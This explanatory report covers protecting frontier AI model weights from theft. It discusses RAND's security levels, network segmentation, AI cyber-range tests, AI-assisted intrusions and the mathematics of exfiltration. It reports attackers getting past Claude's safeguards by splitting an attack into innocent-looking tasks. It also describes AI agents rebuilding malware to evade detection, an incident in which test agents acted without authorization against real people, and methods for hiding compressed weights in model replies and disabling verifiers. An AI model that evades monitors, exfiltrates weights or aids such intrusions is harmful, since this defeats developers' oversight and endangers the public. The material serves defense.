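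The scores are easy to misread as the chance that an attacker would steal a frontier lab's weights. RAND asked the experts to imagine an average technology company with defenses at SL1, except where the attack had to overcome a particular defense, which they were to assume was in place. An attack also counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. If a theft needed three steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and the steps were independent, the chance of completing it would be

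$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.34$$

Repeated attempts work in the attacker's favor. Three independent operations, each with a 30% chance, would succeed at least once with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^3 \approx 0.66$$

In real attacks, steps and attempts are rarely independent. A password that opens one system may open the next, while a failed attempt may alert the defender.

RAND used the scores to build its security levels. It generally assigned a defense to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method the defense was meant to stop. Raising a score from 1 to 2 could therefore add a requirement, although RAND adjusted the lists after consulting the experts further.

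### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and about the less capable attackers. Their opinions varied much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical access, supply chains and human spies. They disagreed especially about access to zero-days at scale and about *side-channel attacks*, which infer secrets from a machine's power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing. Most agreed that nobody could be very certain about attacks specific to AI.

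They also agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and differed mostly on details at SL3. Above SL3 they disagreed fundamentally. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Much of the expense of SL4 and SL5 is unnecessary if the first group is right, while if the second is right, even those levels don't protect against the most determined states.

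Another dispute was over how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some experts insisted on reducing the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests getting around the dispute by having researchers work through an interface that gives results without letting them copy the file. An attacker could then do less with a researcher's stolen account, so the number of accounts matters less. The experts also disagreed about limits on how fast data can leave systems with access to the weights.

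The experts overwhelmingly supported sound basic infrastructure, which lets a security team see and control its systems, and confidential computing as the next strategic step. But they found it easier to agree on which measures belonged in a security level than on which of those measures mattered most. The study therefore offers little help in choosing among the measures to a developer that can't afford them all.

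### From SL3 to SL4

At SL3, developers must already assume that an attacker may be an employee, have a zero-day or know the system better than they do. At SL4, they must also stop relying on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the most important points.

| Area | SL3 | Additional measures at SL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage with hardware limits on output |
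| Access to the weights | Software that hinders copying; approval by several people | Specialized hardware for every external interface |
| Protection in use | Minimal, trusted code around the weights | Confidential computing |
| Monitoring | Automatic detection of anomalies and manual checks | Hardware protection for the logs |
| Testing | An elite outside team, including tests of insider threats | Manual and automated attempts to remove the weights |
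| Defense in depth | Two independent security layers | Four independent security layers |

An intruder with an administrator's account could switch off a limit or a log that exists only in software. That is a good reason for the hardware requirements, whatever the exact probabilities in RAND's table. But the requirements are expensive, may require changes to how companies set up data centers, and can slow down research.

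RAND recommended that developers start improving security before they reach SL4. Its urgent priorities include gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces and starting insider threat programs. It also recommends that outside *red teams*, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission, realistically imitate the relevant attackers. In 2024, RAND thought developers could complete most of its priorities within about a year but had not yet done so comprehensively. The priorities also included confidential computing, which RAND considered harder.

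RAND claimed that nobody could at the time protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop and deploy. Elsewhere, the study limits the first claim to defenses built from off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice, which leaves open whether a special design could work.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* now argues that operators can build such a design with proven technology. The design has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. This answers part of the 2024 objection, but a public chatbot with frequent updates and millions of users would not fit those conditions.

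Others have remained pessimistic. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would require unprecedented security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's method to research ideas, list 44 attack vectors, and conclude that some measures at the top two security levels may require government help. Weights are easier to keep in one place than ideas, so the same measures should disrupt a lab's daily work less when used to protect weights. Guo and Tomlinson add that AI has increasingly reduced the cost and skill needed to develop zero-day attacks since 2024, so an operation with OC3 resources may now be able to do some of what RAND's experts expected only from OC4.

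### The interview studies of 2025

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security for *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* (2025). The paper concludes that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It focuses on attack methods that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's capabilities, or fall between the responsibilities of several vendors.

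RAND's experts were sharply divided on side-channel attacks. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, but notes that manufacturers' secrecy about their designs makes this hard for independent researchers to check. Testing the hardware could settle the question, which more expert interviews are unlikely to do.

The think tank also considers how a thief could send the weights out, whether over the main network, the management network or a hidden channel. The BMCs are on the management network, so an intruder who reaches them may have both a way to the weights and a way to send them out. Limiting outgoing data only at the developer's main gateway would leave the management network route open.

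Among other measures, IAPS recommended that NIST's Computer Security Division and Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a security standard for AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson work for those two bodies, and their draft, a threat analysis with basic recommendations, is a first step toward such a standard. IAPS also wanted AI companies and governments to share information about incidents and near misses, which would give later studies better evidence than opinion.

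*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) makes much more alarming claims. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they spent a year on the research and visited a data center with former US special forces who specialize in cyberespionage. They heard of one attack in which somebody stole intellectual property from a top American company's AI data center, and another on a component at a different site that would have shut the site down for months if it had succeeded.

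These are the closest things to observed cases in the expert studies, but Harris and Harris heard about them secondhand and do not name the companies. Perrigo doesn't specify whether the stolen property included weights. According to War on the Rocks, Gladstone believes Chinese intelligence probably already has access to weights and model architectures, but there is no public proof of this.

Harris and Harris also claim that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months to a year. The method is redacted, so outsiders cannot check the figure. They also randomized the length of the redacted passages, which prevents readers from estimating how much evidence is missing.

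A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could allow weights to be stolen, one of which stayed open for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated. Other researchers said that security at frontier labs had improved somewhat over the previous year but remained completely inadequate against states. RAND's view is similar, though some of the agreement may arise because the field is small and the studies consult the same people. For example, Asher Brass Gershovich is an author of both the IAPS study and RAND's study of research ideas.

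### Checking estimates without a known theft

Nobody can check forecasters' probabilities for state theft of frontier weights against results, because there are no confirmed cases and no count of failed attempts. Forecasters can normally make this comparison, and their estimates deserve some trust if the events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time.

Other intrusions are a weak test of RAND's estimates. Storm-0558's use of a stolen Microsoft signing key probably belongs in RAND's category of stolen login secrets, where a standard state operation has an estimated 20% to 40% chance of success. One success is compatible with that estimate, but also with a much higher or lower one, because nobody knows how many groups tried and failed. RAND also discarded estimates that known cases contradicted, so those cases can't independently test the ones it kept.

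Experts' views on zero-days have better support. The Intercept (2017) describes an earlier RAND study of about 200 zero-days from a company that sells them to governments and other customers. On average, they stayed usable for 6.9 years before someone discovered or accidentally fixed them. About a quarter lasted a decade or longer, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months. A state can therefore stockpile zero-days for years, which makes RAND's high scores for zero-days at scale plausible. The data do not show how common such flaws are in the systems around model weights, and AI tools that find flaws quickly may have shortened their lifespans since the study.

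A more recent RAND estimate gave OC4 operations a 20% to 40% chance of succeeding through distillation, a score that includes the attacker's willingness to try. The campaigns that Anthropic reported in September 2026 offer a partial check on this estimate. They suggest that the experts may have underestimated how many rivals would attempt distillation, but the number of exchanges doesn't measure how closely the resulting models matched Claude.

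RAND thinks its estimates are more likely to be too low than too high, because states keep their best methods secret. That is reasonable, but experts who spend their careers on security failures may also overrate attackers, and no data show which error is larger. The uncertainty matters little for cheap measures such as deleting unneeded copies of the weights, which is sensible whether a state's chance of finding one is 50% or 90%. It matters much more when deciding whether to rebuild a data center around special hardware, which is expensive and is the measure experts disagree about most.

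## Tests on live and simulated networks: what stops an intruder's movement

RAND's experts expected very little resistance to lateral movement at an ordinary company. A test can check such an opinion by having someone play the intruder on a real or simulated network. The organizers also see failed attempts, which case reports usually leave out. Most of the tests concern two defenses, segmentation and detecting unusual network activity.

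### Segmentation on a small network

Under a *default-deny* rule, a firewall blocks every connection that is not on a list. Take again the imaginary company with thirty laptops, a VPN gateway, an account server, an update server, four model servers and one server that stores the weights. If any of these 38 machines can contact any other, the number of possible connections, counting each direction separately, is

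$$38 \times 37 = 1{,}406$$

Of these, 870 (30 × 29) run from one laptop to another, and staff hardly ever need them. Suppose the company now allows laptops to contact only the account server, the update server and the model servers, and to contact the model servers only to send requests to the model.

| Machines that one compromised laptop can contact | No segmentation | Default-deny |
|---|---|---|
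| Other laptops | 29 | 0 |
| VPN gateway | 1 | 0 |
| Account server | 1 | 1 |
| Update server | 1 | 1 |
| Model servers | 4 | 4, for requests only |
| Weight store | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 6 |

The rule removes 31 of the 37 direct connections, but the update server can still send commands to every machine. An intruder on a laptop can therefore still reach any other machine, and the weights, in two steps by going through the update server.

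The company can close that route by giving the server room its own update server, which laptops cannot contact, and limiting the existing one to the office. A laptop could then reach the weight store only through the model servers, which accept nothing from laptops except requests. A stolen administrator's password would no longer be enough, and the intruder would need to exploit a flaw in the program that answers the requests or control the workstation from which administrators manage the server room.

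### An account on the wrong machine

Each login leaves a record of the account, the source and destination machines, and the time. A monitoring team can learn which combinations are normal. If an administrator's account has only logged in from one workstation and suddenly logs in from an accountant's laptop, the team should get an alert even though the password was correct. The administrator may have borrowed the laptop, so somebody has to check. An intruder working from the administrator's own workstation would not trigger this alert.

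Segmentation makes detection easier. On the undivided network, a laptop that tries every other machine makes 37 permitted connections. Under the default-deny rule, the firewall blocks 31 of these and can record each blocked attempt. No laptop needs to contact the weight store, so a single attempt justifies an alarm.

### An exercise on a live network

In November 2024 CISA published the results of a red-team exercise that an American critical infrastructure organization had requested. The team got in through a remote-control program that an outside company had left on a web server after an earlier security test. The team then crossed the DMZ into the internal network, took full control of the organization's accounts and reached several sensitive business systems.

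The defenders discovered evidence of the team's first activity, but they did not act promptly on the malicious traffic through the DMZ and left much of what the team did on Windows machines unchallenged. CISA concluded that the organization had relied too heavily on EDR software on individual machines and had too few protections in the network.

The intruder in CISA's seventeen-month case took a very similar route, from a web server in the DMZ to the internal accounts. One exercise cannot establish how common the weakness is, but it shows that detection achieves little if nobody acts on it.

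### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well AI systems can attack a network on their own, using simulated networks called *cyber ranges* that are built for attack practice. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The goal, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, including credential theft and lateral movement, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

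According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The models that anyone can download were less capable. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is less than seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. But attempts are cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, a run with the full allowance of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

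These results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-defended network. The models started with access to the network, and the range had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. The designers also built a path through the four subnetworks, so the range cannot show whether a boundary with no such path would hold. The results do show that current AI systems can find a long path, if one exists, without human direction. AISI plans to add active defenses.

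### Ranges with defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) compares attacks on simulated networks with and without an AI defender. Without one, the AI attackers succeeded in 41% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 then served as the defender on two larger networks.

| Simulated network | Result with the AI defender |
|---|---|
| Military intelligence, 15 machines | The attacker took over no machines; the defender contained the attack in 48 minutes |
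| Enterprise, about 20 machines | The attacker took over 45% fewer machines and needed three times as long |

On the enterprise network, the defender slowed the attacker but did not keep it out. Tripling the attacker's time is valuable if a human team uses the delay to cut off the attacker, but much less valuable if nobody responds to the alert for days.

A smaller model that an organization can run on its own premises did as well as Opus 4.6 on the military network. On the enterprise network, it detected the attacker in about 20 minutes, ten times faster than Opus 4.6. The researchers attribute the remaining difficulties there to instructions they had not adapted to the network, an explanation that further tests could confirm. Running the model on-premises also keeps sensitive logs in-house, as Hugging Face did with the model it used in its investigation.

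All successful moves between machines in these experiments relied on login credentials. According to the paper, monitoring mattered most in the contest between attacker and defender. Both findings fit the Brickstorm and Microsoft intrusions, in which the intruders used valid logins to cross boundaries and nobody noticed in time.

Security software on each machine does not remove the need to monitor the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on simulated corporate networks, and some systems altered their attack programs to get past the defenses on individual machines.

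*SecRespond* (2026) tested AI agents on networks that an attacker had already compromised. All the models were better at finding traces of the attack than at planning repairs, and none completely detected and repaired the damage in any scenario. They did worse as the attacks became longer and broader. A developer that used such an agent after a months-long intrusion would still need people to confirm that the intruder was gone.

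### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

Real attackers have automated much of the same work. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. In November it announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the tool against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

According to BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025), Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only a handful of times in each intrusion. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks and presenting them as routine security testing. The campaign breached only a small number of its targets. Claude sometimes invented passwords, which is a handicap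 when an intruder needs valid logins to move through a network.

Anthropic was highly confident in its attribution. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* notes that independent agencies had not confirmed the attribution and quotes a Chinese embassy spokesperson who called it "unfounded speculation".

By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same methods in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In one criminal case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

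The Russian-linked group behind the North African intrusion used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. This weakens defenses that look for known malicious files. It has much less effect on alerts for accounts logging in from unusual machines, because rebuilding the malware doesn't change which machine it logs in from.

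### Artex and the American agencies

In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released Artex, a free program for testing a network's defenses. It connects to outside AI models, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, instead of including its own. The developer withdrew it on October 8 after reports of abuse, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports that copies and a commercial version are still circulating.

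On November 13 the FBI warned that attackers had been using Artex since at least August. Some had gone from first targeting an organization to holding privileged access in under three hours. IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* points out that this time is from the fastest cases, not an average.

Artex lets a small group attack many organizations at once, though most attempts seem to fail. In October attackers used it against customers of ConnectWise, which sells software to IT providers. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments, whereas NDTV Profit describes attempted sign-ins. The second version is more plausible because iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*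 reports that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, or about 7%. The same article cites CrowdStrike's finding that a Chinese espionage group used Artex against more than 200 organizations and compromised at least nine. Both counts may miss undiscovered intrusions. A low success rate across hundreds of targets also does little to show that a company singled out by a state would be safe.

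According to CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (November 30, 2026), Artex and similar tools have changed only the speed and scale of attacks, not the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Britain's NCSC likewise found the tools exploiting default or leaked passwords and faulty settings. Artex users stole the data of about 67,000 people from South Korean banks that lacked multi-factor authentication. Basic defenses should therefore still work, although Amazon has reported that Chinese hackers may have found a zero-day with a similar tool, Cairn, while breaking into Asian universities.

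On December 4, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI tools to breach several US agencies. Much of that account relies on unnamed officials, and the public evidence varies by claim.

| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers used AI hacking tools against federal civilian agencies | CISA's alert | Officially confirmed, without a number or names |
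| Intruders breached systems at the FBI, the CIA and the Agriculture Department | Disclosures in October and November | Disclosed; the extent is unclear |
| Intruders used Artex in the FBI and Agriculture Department breaches | New York Times, citing US officials | Reported, not publicly confirmed |
| The hackers were linked to China | New York Times, citing US officials | Suspected; China denies it |

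*CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) lists the agencies that disclosed breaches and notes that CISA declined to say how many it had helped. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the FBI's alert did not connect Artex to these breaches or attribute them to China. The CIA system was unclassified and used to analyze public information, and an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the breach involved no classified data.

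The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that China opposes and cracks down on hacking, and objected to using cybersecurity issues to smear the country, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. None of these accounts describes how the intruders moved inside the agencies' networks, so we cannot tell from them which internal defenses failed.

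### Responding to a faster intruder

A human response works only if the defenders finish before the intruder does:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{intruder}}$$

An alert may arrive within seconds, but the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour, as Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems observes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). If an intruder needs three hours, a team that takes an hour to decide has less than two hours to notice and understand the alert. At its pace on the simulated enterprise network, Opus 4.6 would have detected that intruder too late. Some intrusions go from first entry to data theft in minutes, too fast for a team to meet before acting.

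Segmentation doesn't have this problem because a firewall applies its rules automatically. Faster attacks are therefore a reason to spend more on limiting connections and permissions in advance. Roth recommends going further by removing every service, login and vendor connection that a company cannot justify. CISA advises giving public-facing devices and applications access only to the internal systems they need, which would also have limited the intruders at Hugging Face.

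Speed also makes an attacker easier to detect, because automated tools make bursts of requests that a monitoring team can recognize. CISA recommends watching for these bursts and for security software that suddenly stops running. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* describes *honeytokens*, such as fake logins placed where no legitimate user would go. An agent that methodically tries everything it finds is likely to try these, and any use of one is a strong sign of an intruder. A developer could place a fake weight file beside the real one for the same purpose, though a patient human who already knows which file to take would avoid it.

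Outgoing traffic can also reveal automated activity. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that by then, AI agents in the test had already taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

Defenders could automate their response as well, but they have more to lose from a mistake than an attacker, who hardly cares if a tool crashes someone else's server. A company that automatically shuts down its own servers may cause the outage it feared. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defense may therefore fall behind automated attack. The NCSC suggests estimating the risk of each defensive action and automating the least risky first. CISA recommends naming in advance who may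 carry out the actions that still need a person, and testing those actions before an incident.

Cutting off access to an AI developer's weight store is a good candidate for automation. Servers already answering users have the weights in memory and can keep running, so a false alarm would mainly delay new servers and restarts. An automatic block could act within seconds, without waiting for staff, to stop an unfamiliar account from reading the stored weights, but it would not stop an intruder who is already on a model server.

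## Calculations and models: how fast weights can leave a data center

An intruder who controls a model server can read the weights from its memory but still has to get them out of the data center. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, Karvonen (2024) points out that weights can leave only physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. An *egress limit* caps how much data may leave through that connection in a given time.

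The cap is useful because weights take up terabytes, while a chatbot mostly sends out short texts. Users' prompts are often longer than the replies, but they travel inward and don't count toward the cap. No cap that lets a business operate would stop the theft of a password or a folder of emails, which fits into a few seconds of normal traffic. Without a cap, a 100-gigabit-per-second link can move a terabyte in 80 seconds.

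Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 proposal, estimated that the data a lab's best model sends out over its lifetime would probably exceed the size of its weights by at most a few orders of magnitude, because a developer that expected much heavier use would do better to spend the money on training a stronger model. According to the proposal, this reasoning is weaker for cheaper models, which developers deliberately build for heavy use.

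### The time a theft takes

Suppose the weights have size *S* and the thief compresses them by a factor *c*. The data center sends out data at a total rate *R*, and the thief can use a share *f* of that traffic. The thief has to send *S/c* and can send *fR* per day, so the theft takes

$$T = \frac{S}{c \times f \times R}$$

If a data center sends out 400 gigabytes a day and a thief can use 1% of that traffic, for example, the thief can remove four gigabytes a day. One terabyte of weights would then take 250 days to steal, or about 16 days if compressed sixteen-fold.

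| Share of traffic the thief can use | Without compression | With 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 days | just under 4 hours |
| 10% | 25 days | 1.6 days |
| 1% | 250 days | 16 days |

The limit alone guarantees only the times in the first row. The times in the other rows depend on how much traffic the thief can use unnoticed. Half of the espionage intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data went undiscovered for at least 122 days, so a defender has a reasonable chance of interrupting a 250-day theft but a much smaller chance of interrupting a 16-day one.

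The example's 400 gigabytes a day may be too low for a large developer. The post *text compression can help secure model weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces one terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A reader commenting on the post suggests one to ten terabytes for both a data center's daily output and the weights. At one terabyte a day, the example's 250 days become 100, and its 16 days become about six.

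A developer also has to set the limit above its average traffic to cope with busy hours. If the data center sends 400 gigabytes on an average day but the daily limit is 800, a thief who used the remaining 400 could take the uncompressed weights in 2.5 days. Outgoing traffic would double, which the developer should notice, but with 16-fold compression the theft would take less than four hours.

### Compression that suits a thief

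Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how small a thief could make the weights. Two of them had already claimed up to 16-fold compression in a 2024 workshop paper, *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

Their method divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the most similar entry in a shared list. The thief then needs to send only the list and the number of the chosen entry for each group. With 256 entries and groups of eight weights, for example, each number takes eight bits, which is one bit per weight instead of 16, plus a little for the list. The method then compresses the remaining errors in the same way. After the theft, the thief rebuilds approximate weights from the list and trains the model briefly to repair the damage.

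A commercial service has little use for weights in this form. It calculates with them for every token, so it needs a format that its chips can process quickly, and it would lose customers if quality dropped. Compression methods designed for such services keep quality high up to about fourfold compression. A thief has to unpack the weights only once and can repair them with some further training, which takes less work than training a frontier model from scratch. For the smaller of the two models in the main tests, this repair used one billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount used in the original training.

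Brown and colleagues measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression from 16 bits | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
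| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The paper's headline figure of 16-fold compression is a generous rounding of the 14-fold result. The larger model lost far more quality, but its repair training used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what the smaller one received, so the tests can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Brown and colleagues also claim that 100-fold compression may be possible, based on a 70-billion-parameter model whose numbers stayed close to the originals at 0.1 bits per parameter, but they did not test what that model could still do. These results don't show how well a frontier model would perform after compression, particularly on tasks harder than multiple-choice questions.

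The compression ratio also depends on the starting format. If the one-terabyte file in the example already uses eight bits per parameter, reducing that to 1.15 bits compresses the file only sevenfold, and the theft would take 36 days instead of 16.

### Hiding weights in replies

A data center that sends out only replies to users can inspect its traffic and block anything in another format. Brown and colleagues therefore assume that the thief uses *steganography*, hiding the weights inside innocent-looking replies to accounts the thief controls. They also assume that the thief has already taken over the model server and can read the unencrypted weights, but cannot carry a storage drive out of the building.

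The paper assumes a service with 100 million daily users, where a thief could control up to 200,000 accounts without attracting attention. Hidden data could make up as much as a tenth of each reply. For text, this limit is based on earlier work that hid about five bits per word. The thief could then use 0.2% × 10%, or 0.02%, of the traffic. The table applies these upper limits to the paper's hypothetical model, which has 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes.

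| Daily output per user | Theft time without compression | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

Sending each user one image a day shortens the time needed to steal the weights more than compressing them 32-fold does. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce the final images and audio, and limiting the traffic between them. The servers with the valuable weights would then send out little more than text.

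The scenario also includes a fixed chance *p* of discovery each day, so the thief succeeds with probability

$$(1-p)^T$$

At the paper's assumed detection risk of 0.1% a day, the text-only theft has about a 0.2% chance of success without compression and an 83% chance with it. These probabilities are less reliable than the theft times because the 0.1% is a guess, and the calculation keeps it the same however many accounts the thief uses. The calculation also leaves out the computing work needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which could attract attention.

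Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that change the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress increased the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights is meant to keep pieces stolen on different days from fitting together, but a thief can defeat this by first converting each piece to a standard arrangement. A hidden watermark recording when and where a copy was in use survived further training, though the researchers didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. The watermark is cheap and could help investigators find the compromised server, but only if they obtain the stolen copy.

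### Recomputing the replies

Karvonen's filter looked for hidden data by flagging replies to which a language model assigned a low probability. It would catch long strings of random-looking words, but a careful thief can hide data in small choices between equally natural words. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking whether the developer's model would have produced a reply's exact words.

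The paper describes the problem as a game in which the adversary fully controls the inference server. The adversary receives a random bit string, which stands for the weights, and has to hide it in a reply. A verifier then decides whether to flag the reply. The adversary wins if the verifier does not flag the reply and an outside accomplice can recover the entire string.

For each token, the model calculates probabilities for all possible tokens, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a *seed*. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore pick the same tokens, so the verifier should be able to detect a token that the thief has changed.

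In practice, honest replies differ slightly. Computers round their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests a server is processing at once. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from OpenAI's 4o-mini model with the same seed. At about 95% of the points in the resulting texts, there was only one continuation, and at nearly all the others there were two. On their own machine, where they controlled the workload, a Llama model had a single continuation at 99.8% of the points.

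The verifier recomputes a random sample of replies and works out which tokens honest rounding could have produced at each position. If there is only one, the thief can't hide anything there. If there are two, the thief can hide one bit by choosing between them. When the verifier accepts $A_t$ tokens at position *t*, the reply can hide at most

$$\sum_t \log_2 A_t \text{ bits}$$

If the check accepts either of two tokens at ten positions in a 500-token reply, and only one token at every other position, the reply can hide at most ten bits. Without the check, a thief who could choose any token in the model's vocabulary could send about 16 bits per token, or about 8,000 bits per reply.

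### What the verifier achieved

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest model, the verifier limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the maximum. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends a terabyte a day would then take more than 200 days instead of one. They note that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be worth having.

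The 200-day estimate assumes uncompressed weights. Compressing them 14-fold would cut the time to about two weeks. The estimate also assumes that the thief can use every reply the service sends. A thief who receives only 0.2% of the replies would need 500 times as long.

False alarms could be a problem, but the paper is inconsistent about their rate, which is below 0.01 (one token in a hundred) in the abstract and 0.01% (one in ten thousand) in the introduction. For replies of 500 tokens, the first rate means up to five false alarms per reply and the second about one in every 20 replies. At either rate, a large service would produce too many alarms for a security team to investigate individually. The team would have to group them by account, machine or period, and Rinberg and colleagues don't recommend a particular grouping because a thief could spread the data across any of these.

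Checking a reply costs less than writing it. The verifier can process the complete text in one pass instead of token by token, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput. It also doesn't have to check everything. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one:

$$1 - 0.99^{460} \approx 0.99$$

However, one suspicious reply may be hard to tell from a false alarm. The verifier would need to sample 12,460 replies to have the same chance of including at least 100 suspicious ones.

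All of this assumes that the intruder doesn't control the verifier. If one administrator account gives access to both the verifier and the system it checks, an intruder with that account can switch off the check or change its code. The intruder must also be unable to alter the log of replies, choose the seeds or predict which replies the verifier will check. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier on separate hardware, perhaps under a different team, and limiting its output to little more than its verdicts. Limiting the output is important because the verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which an intruder could also try to steal.

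The tests covered only text, so images and audio would need other checks. The method detects theft but doesn't stop it unless the developer holds each reply until it passes the check.

### Making the honest traffic smaller

A developer can also lower *R* by compressing the model's replies before they leave the data center. Redwood Research proposed dividing the service between an inner data center, which holds the valuable model, and an outer one, which communicates with users. Both would have a copy of a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The weaker model would predict each token of the reply, and the inner data center would send only the information needed to correct the predictions.

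*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, tested how far such compression can go. According to the accompanying post, the compression program gzip reduces text to about 33% of its size, and language models reduce Wikipedia text to about 10%. On real chatbot conversations, a general model reached 18%, and versions adapted to particular subjects reached 9%. A developer that achieved 9% could set its limit about 11 times lower, which would nearly cancel the thief's 14-fold compression if the thief's share of the traffic stayed the same.

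The researchers also tried a much more extreme method, in which a small model drafts an answer and then revises it after the large model has answered ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model sends only ten bits. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. They don't consider the method ready for production.

### Every exit counts

*R* has to include every route out of the data center. Rinberg and colleagues describe a thief who copies encrypted weights from a poorly guarded backup service and then needs only the decryption key from the main data center. A key is a few dozen bytes long, so no practical egress limit would stop it. A developer's own tools can also be a route out, for example if a valid login lets someone save a training checkpoint to outside cloud storage.

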